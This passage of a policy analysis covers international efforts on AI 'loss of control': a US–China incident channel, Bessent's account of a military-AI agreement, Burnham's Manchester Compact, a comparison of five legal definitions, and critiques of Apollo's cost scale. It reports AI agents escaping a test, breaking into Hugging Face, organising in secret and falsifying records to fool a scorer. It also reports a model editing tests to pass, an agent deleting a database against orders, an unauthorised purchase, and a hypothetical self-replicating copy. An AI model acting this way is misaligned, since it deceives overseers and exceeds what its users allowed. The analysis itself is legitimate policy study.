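Late on 25 September, the White House announced a US–China dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of "super intelligence", the administration's term for all AI, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) mentions a comparison with the Cold War "red telephone", but points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

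A channel like this could be very useful in a loss of control. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. To the Chinese engineers, this would look like an American cyberattack, and their government might retaliate. A prompt call from Washington could prevent retaliation and include technical details to help the engineers remove the agent.

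The call would work only if the Chinese government believed it. A state that had deliberately attacked its rival could also blame a runaway agent, so each government would want evidence, such as the company's logs, that the other would be reluctant to hand over. The American government would also have to learn of the escape promptly, whereas news of the Medicare breach took months to reach the Australian government.

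The administration also limited how far such talks could go. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science policy, who warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". His concern was other governments' control over American AI.

### Shenzhen

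Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account quotes Trump on bilateral relations and Taiwan but includes no remarks from him on AI.

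Trump opposed global rules on AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026) and warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Yet BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed on some guardrails. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. His opposition to global rules is consistent with the agreement if each country sets its own guardrails, but neither leader has said what the guardrails are.

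The most concrete claim came a day later from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. In a television interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described the agreement in three ways:

- People should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".
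- Neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

These commitments are quite different. The first would cover a drone choosing between two targets, and perhaps software that decides where to send spare parts. Under the third, a general could start an operation and leave every later decision to machines.

The claim of a military agreement rests on Bessent's interview, and Xinhua's account mentions neither the agreement nor any agreed guardrails. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that agreement, so written commitments on this subject are possible. Unless the two governments publish a text,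 the evidence for the 2026 agreement is Bessent's memory of it and whatever China is willing to confirm.

### Control over weapons

Human control of weapons is also a separate issue from an AI system escaping control, because it concerns who makes a decision rather than whether a system does what people have decided.

A border gun that automatically fires at anything that crosses would break a rule requiring human involvement, because no person decides on each shot. But its commanders would still control it, since it does what they intended and they can switch it off whenever they like. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were out of human control, but a rule about military decisions would not have stopped them, because they had nothing to do with weapons.

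The two subjects overlap when armed forces use AI that might be misaligned. An officer who has to approve every strike can then stop the system from acting on its own aims, if the officer has time to think. If the system proposes 180 targets an hour, the officer has 20 seconds for each one and may see only the information the system has selected.

The AI Action Summit and the summits before it dealt only with civilian AI, according to a note to the 2025 summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The agreement that Bessent described therefore covers almost exactly what the summits left out, and does not apply to an experimental model inside a company. Because both subjects are called "human control", people could easily mistake progress on one for progress on the other.

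### The Manchester Compact

Eleven days after the Shenzhen talks, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the most direct appeal so far by a head of government for an international agreement on loss of control. Speaking to a committee of senior members of Parliament, Burnham called on nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will preside over the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

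1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail roughly restates the definition of loss of control as a requirement, and the last is mostly about misuse. Burnham's main reason for urgency was automated AI research. He feared a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction, in ways people might be unable to understand or control.

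Burnham had received a letter from the AI Security Institute dated the day before his appearance. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter's warning that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. The letter also described how much companies already rely on AI to build AI. For instance, OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

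The letter makes the first guardrail hard to interpret. If "AI does what we want" is a condition for releasing a model, then by the institute's own account no developer can be sure its model qualifies, and strict enforcement would stop the industry. If it is only an aim, any government can sign it without changing anything. A workable version would probably focus on the second half of the guardrail, detecting problems and intervening, because testers can measure how often a monitor catches a misbehaving agent and how quickly people can shut the agent down.

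The other three guardrails resemble duties that already exist in the EU and, in weaker form, in California. The AI Security Institute planned to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Until then, the compact has no definitions, deadlines or penalties.

### Is humanity the thing to protect?

In Buzan and Wæver's theory, a macrosecuritization would require someone with authority to declare that humanity is under threat, the great powers to accept this, and exceptional measures to follow.

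In autumn 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, both quoted the extinction statement in speeches. But none of the four joint summit texts mentions a risk to humanity's survival. Burnham came close to describing such a risk in 2026, when he warned that "the world" was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He asked countries to protect human control but did not say what would happen to people without it.

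The great powers have not jointly accepted the claim. China's framework links loss of control to human survival, and Xi has raised human control with Trump at two summits in a row. But Xi asked for communication and coordination, which are part of ordinary diplomacy. Ten days before Xi's visit to the White House, Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. Berkowitz reports that Trump has described beating China as the main thing that matters in the AI race.

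Bessent's interview included both of Sears's competing narratives. Bessent presented the military agreement as something the two countries shared regardless of competition. He also argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Only the second narrative, of rivalry, has led to exceptional measures. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The aim of this unusually deep interference in trade was to hold back a rival. Chip limits might slow dangerous AI development in China as a side effect, but they might equally convince Chinese leaders that caution is too risky.

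AI therefore fails the test at the second step, because the United States has not accepted the claim, and at the third, because nobody has taken an exceptional measure on humanity's behalf. A working incident channel would still make a catastrophe less likely, even if neither president ever mentioned extinction, and riskification of this kind may be easier for them to agree on. But riskification is less likely to be enough if the danger requires something drastic, such as a joint halt to training the most powerful models.

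### A formula or a first draft?

One explanation for the popularity of "human control" is that people can endorse it without giving anything up. Nobody favours uncontrolled AI, and the phrase doesn't specify which humans should be in control. A Chinese official could take it to mean the state, an American executive could take it to mean the company, and both could still endorse it. On 19 November, Xi called for human control and Trump rejected global rules, two positions that don't contradict each other.

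The summit record also suggests that agreement on wording does not always last. The Seoul ministers named specific behaviours and set themselves a deadline for proposing thresholds. The deadline passed nine months later, and the next two summit texts left the subject out.

The other explanation is that governments have to agree on what to call a danger before they can write rules about it. The best evidence for this comes from the EU, where Recital 110 of the AI Act repeats word for word the Bletchley phrase about issues of control. The code of practice then turned it into a definition, and the Commission can now fine companies that neglect their duties under the Act.

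The EU was already writing its AI Act before the Bletchley summit, so the summit supplied vocabulary for a law that was coming anyway. The EU also has institutions that can make such wording legally binding and punish violations, while no institution has that power over the United States and China. Even in Europe, 33 months passed between the Bletchley wording and the power to impose fines. By comparison, Anthropic's models took nine months to go from rarely completing Palisade's replication test to usually completing it.

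So far the first explanation fits relations between the United States and China better. It would start to look wrong if the two governments agreed to report incidents that could embarrass them through the incident channel, for example by notifying each other within 48 hours whenever a model copies its weights out of a developer's systems. Such an agreement would require each government to find out what its own companies' models were doing, which neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul text requires.

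Burnham's compact faces a similar difficulty, because the G20 normally works by consensus and Stan reports that the United States has asked it not to govern AI. Burnham could weaken the four guardrails until Trump accepts them, or keep them specific and go ahead without one of the great powers, as the ministers did in Seoul.

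## What the official definitions count, compared

Five official texts define loss of control differently, so two governments that promised to warn each other about it would first have to agree on which events count. The European code and the United Nations panel define it by what people can no longer do, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill by how the system behaves, the International AI Safety Report by how hard it is to recover, and California's SB 53 mainly by who gets hurt.

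### Five events

These five events, in rough order of severity, bring out the differences:

1. A user asks a model to write code that passes a set of tests, and the model edits the tests instead.
2. A coding agent deletes a company's database after its user has told it not to change anything.
3. OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face.
4. A copy of a model spreads across rented servers, earns enough money to pay for them, and takes engineers five months to remove. This case is hypothetical.
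5. An AI system that nobody can stop kills everyone.

| Event | EU code | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | SB 53 | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on a test | Disputed | No | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Deleted database | Disputed | No | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Hugging Face break-in | Disputed | No | Not as loss of control | Yes | Disputed |
| Copy that takes months to remove | Depends on the model | Depends on the cost | Depends on the harm | Yes | Yes |
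| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The five definitions agree only about extinction, which would leave nobody to apply them.

The EU and UN definitions both use the word "reliably" without specifying an acceptable failure rate, which is the main difficulty in the first two rows. Someone whose model edits the tests has failed to direct it, but one failure is little evidence of whether they can direct it reliably. Most people would call a model reliable if it cheated on 1 task in 10,000, but few would if it cheated on 1 in 3.

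In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research concede that the European wording could cover both events, but they give two reasons for reading it more narrowly. First, the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and one deleted database would hardly have that. Second, they found no detailed scenario in the literature with such a mild outcome. The legal reason is persuasive, but the second is weak because they searched works about the implications of future AI progress, which rarely describe incidents as small as a lost database.

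On their reading, the Hugging Face break-in might not count either, since it did little damage. Yet the European Commission has since called the events of that summer "loss-of-control incidents". Both positions can be right, because the code defines a category of risks, not events, and an incident that does little damage can still be evidence of a risk large enough to be systemic.

The definition from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI literally covers the break-in, but the panel does not make clear whether it counts the break-in as loss of control. It presents the break-in as a warning about a route to loss of control, and its press release says that stopping the agents is no assurance that humans "will keep control". Both statements imply that people had not lost control yet. But the panel also writes that it does not predict "severe" loss of control, which suggests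 that milder kinds exist and that the break-in could be one of them.

Under SB 53, the break-in was not a reportable loss of control because it injured nobody. A lawyer could argue that the separate clause on models that deceive their developers applies, since some agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer. If that argument succeeded, OpenAI would have had to report the incident as deception rather than loss of control, and only if the deception also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

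Whether the self-sustaining copy counts depends on a different condition in each definition. In Europe, it depends on whether the model is among the most advanced, because a risk that small models also pose may not be systemic. In the International AI Safety Report, it depends on whether removing the copy is "extremely costly". A clean-up that cost cloud companies a total of $50 million would probably not qualify, but one that cost $50 billion probably would. In California, the copy would have to injure someone or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

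Because of the last two conditions, engineers could not say on the first day whether they were dealing with a loss of control. They would know that the copy kept coming back, but not the final cost or the number of injuries. Under the UN definition or the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, they could say so immediately. Definitions based on outcomes are therefore more useful to courts and statisticians than to emergency planners.

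Even the definitions' agreement about extinction depends on how extinction happens. If a terrorist used an obedient model to design a pathogen that killed everyone, SB 53 would cover it under its clause on weapons, but it would be misuse under the EU, UN and International AI Safety Report definitions. If humanity died out over several decades as AI systems took over its resources, SB 53 might not cover it, because the harm has to come from a single incident.

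### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to organize these definitions by dividing loss of control into three degrees: deviation (easy to contain), bounded (very damaging but containable) and strict (permanent, as in human extinction).

They searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for passages that explained in detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. They kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions: the EU code's, the International AI Safety Report's, the Singapore Consensus's or the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's. Because one match was enough, the bill's very broad definition could have admitted almost any scenario in which an AI system misbehaves.

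They then kept only the 12 scenarios with enough detail to estimate the cost in dollars. For half of these they found an existing estimate for a similar disaster, and for the other half they made their own rough calculation. Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

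The border between deviation and bounded loss of control comes from a 2011 US government assessment of threats to the nation. The assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion, which Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation to $1.4 billion. For floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, the threshold was $100 million. Stix and colleagues chose the highest figure available, so an escaped agent that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would count as a deviation. They found no accepted figure for the upper border, existential catastrophe, and drew that border only as an illustration.

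Eight of the 12 scenarios counted as bounded, four as strict and none as deviations. Stix and colleagues infer that when researchers describe loss of control concretely, they mostly mean disasters that people could eventually contain. But the sample is small and probably overrepresents extinction. Stix and colleagues note that the cost of extinction is unusually easy to estimate, so it was more likely to be included than vaguer disasters.

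The first three events in the table would all count as deviations. Stix and colleagues add another real example, in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They suggest that some such cases could be early warnings of something worse.

The self-sustaining copy is harder to place on their chart, which plots severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) against persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They had too little information to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both, which puts every scenario on the diagonal. A copy that does little harm but takes five months to remove is low on severity and high on persistence, so it belongs off the diagonal, where the method can't put it. The method also can't place a market crash that destroys a trillion dollars in minutes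 and then stops.

### What the scale does to extinction

To fit all 12 scenarios on one chart, Stix and colleagues converted dollars into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A loss of $1 scores 0, and a loss of $550 trillion, their figure for the worst scenarios, scores 100. For an event at the $1.4 billion border, log₁₀(1.4 × 10⁹) is about 9.15 and log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴) is about 14.74, so the score is 100 × 9.15 / 14.74, or about 62.

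| Loss | Score | Share of the maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 41 | 1/550,000,000 |
| $1.4 billion (border of deviation) | 62 | about 1/390,000 |
| $30 billion (cheapest scenario plotted) | 71 | about 1/18,000 |
| $55 trillion | 93 | 1/10 |
| $275 trillion | 98 | 1/2 |
| $550 trillion | 100 | 1 |

The scale is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in the loss adds about 6.8 points, however large the loss already is. A disaster that costs half as much as extinction scores only 2 points less, the same as the difference between losing $1 and losing $2.

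Some compression was unavoidable because, on a linear scale, the $1.4 billion event would score 0.00025 and the least costly plotted scenario about 0.005, and nobody could tell either from zero. Seismologists use logarithmic scales for the same reason. But an official who sees a score of 62 may think of something nearly two-thirds as bad as extinction, which overstates the loss by a factor of about 240,000.

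Measuring extinction in money causes a different problem. $550 trillion is about $69,000 for each of the world's eight billion people. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which would put the deaths alone at $80 quadrillion and give extinction a score of 115 on a scale that stops at 100. Neither figure includes the generations who would never be born, which many people who worry about extinction consider the main loss.

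Measuring harm in money also hides the difference between a disaster people can recover from and one they can't. World output was about $110 trillion in 2024. A depression that halved it for ten years would cost about $550 trillion and score 100, the same as extinction, although billions of people would be alive to rebuild.

Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide their own future, because its outcome is too uncertain for their method. Measuring harm in money would also suit it poorly. An economy run by machines that nobody could overrule might grow faster than today's, and a permanent loss of control would then count as a gain, even though it could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

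They accept that money is an imperfect measure and suggest alternatives, such as scoring how badly an event affects each person's health. That would avoid putting an odd price on a life, but it still would not capture whether the harm is permanent. A separate estimate of recovery time would capture this better, although extinction would then have no finite score and could not be plotted on the chart.

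### A contested story under a technical name

Engineers already use "loss of control" for more ordinary events. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, in car safety that a car has skidded, and in nuclear regulation that someone has lost a radioactive source. Critics can therefore object that the phrase makes a disputed prediction about human extinction from AI sound like an established technical hazard.

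Much of the material for this objection comes from Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. A considerable share of the papers linked the danger to machines becoming conscious, self-aware or autonomous, often without explaining how that would happen. Almost none discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that any such future would depend on. In their view, these scenarios are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

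They also distrust calculated probabilities and thresholds for such events, because numbers make speculation look objective. Apollo's scale is open to the same complaint, since its score for extinction looks like a measurement but depends on the price assigned to the human species.

Bareis and colleagues criticised academic papers rather than official definitions, but the two are connected. Most of the works that Stix and colleagues reviewed never used the phrase "loss of control", so the category is partly a new name for older scenarios. Both reviews include 2024 work by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest.

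Work on loss of control may also leave officials less time for other risks. During the drafting of the European code, large-scale discrimination moved from the main list of risks to an optional one, while loss of control stayed on the main list. Discrimination by AI systems is well documented, and a severe loss of control has never happened. Other EU laws still prohibit discrimination, but the change fits the critics' account of where attention goes. Tucker et al. and Salvaggio add that loss-of-control language draws attention away from the companies responsible. None of the five definitions depends on whether a developer was careless.

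However, the definitions avoid most of what the critics object to in the academic papers. None of them requires a machine to be conscious or superintelligent. An engineer can check whether a shutdown command works without an opinion on extinction. Bareis and colleagues searched the literature in September 2024, almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which required neither consciousness nor a new leap in intelligence.

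That reply works for the milder events in the table but is much weaker for the last row. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of Britain's upper house, notes that experts disagree about when, "if ever", active loss of control will become a significant risk. The critics are right to object if an official text presents evidence about small incidents as settling that question.

A middle position is to expect AI to keep improving quickly, doubt that this will end in superintelligence, and still want society to be better prepared for failures. On this view, preparing for a bounded loss of control, for example with backups and manual controls, makes sense whatever one thinks about extinction. Bareis and colleagues would rather shift attention from worst cases to how companies and institutions use AI now. The two positions overlap, because a hospital that knows how much it depends on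 one company's model is better prepared for a failure and also better understands its current use of AI.

### A threat to everyone as a compliance task

People who want to stop the development of superintelligence have the opposite complaint. *Superintelligent AI*, the home page of the campaign group ControlAI, describes AI as an extinction risk on par with nuclear war and calls for a ban on developing superintelligent systems. In the campaigners' view, a duty to assess loss of control is the wrong kind of rule, because a company can run its tests, file its report and legally release the model while taking a risk that nobody should be allowed to take.

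The best argument for this view came from a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, reported in Gioino (2026), *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that AI companies are unusually likely to think they have solved a safety problem when they have "just applied some duct tape that will fall off later". The agents that attacked Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores" on their alignment tests but still organised in secret. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, told the hearing that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction.

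Kokotajlo's criticism of the tests and the fixes also applies to any rules that rely on them. Suppose that 1 in 20 new models is dangerously misaligned and that tests catch 90 per cent of those. One model in 200 then gets through. If companies release 50 models a year, there is a 22 per cent chance that at least one dangerous model gets through in a given year. Regulators accept failures like this for many products because people can recall the product and improve the test. They could do the same for most dangerous models, which would probably do limited harm before somebody noticed. But nobody could improve the test after a failure that killed everyone.

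Treating the problem as ordinary engineering can also take for granted the most important decision, which is whether anyone should train or deploy more capable systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* lets an analyst start from human extinction as the loss to prevent, so its method can cover the worst case. But it explicitly sets aside that decision, which is the subject of ControlAI's whole campaign, and considers only how to control such systems once they exist.

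Defenders of the category can answer that a ban would need many of the same tests and inspections. Somebody would have to decide whether a training run was likely to produce a superintelligence, and tests of deception, replication and research ability would be the obvious evidence. Inspectors would need access to companies' computers and records, which the European Commission can already demand in some cases. The European code can also already block a model, since a company that follows it must hold the model back if it can't make the risk acceptable.

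Another argument is political. Many officials who would never vote for a ban will vote for testing, and bad results might change their minds about a ban. Stix and colleagues add that a strict loss of control could begin in one country and would affect every other, so each government has a selfish reason to care about its rivals' precautions.

These answers depend on somebody recognising when routine precautions are no longer enough. A company can follow the European code or SB 53 without taking any stronger precautions against extinction than against a billion-dollar accident, so the campaigners' complaint about those texts is largely justified. The complaint applies least to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would have officials study existential threats and propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence. But that makes the bill the easiest target for critics who think speculation about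 extinction has no place in law.
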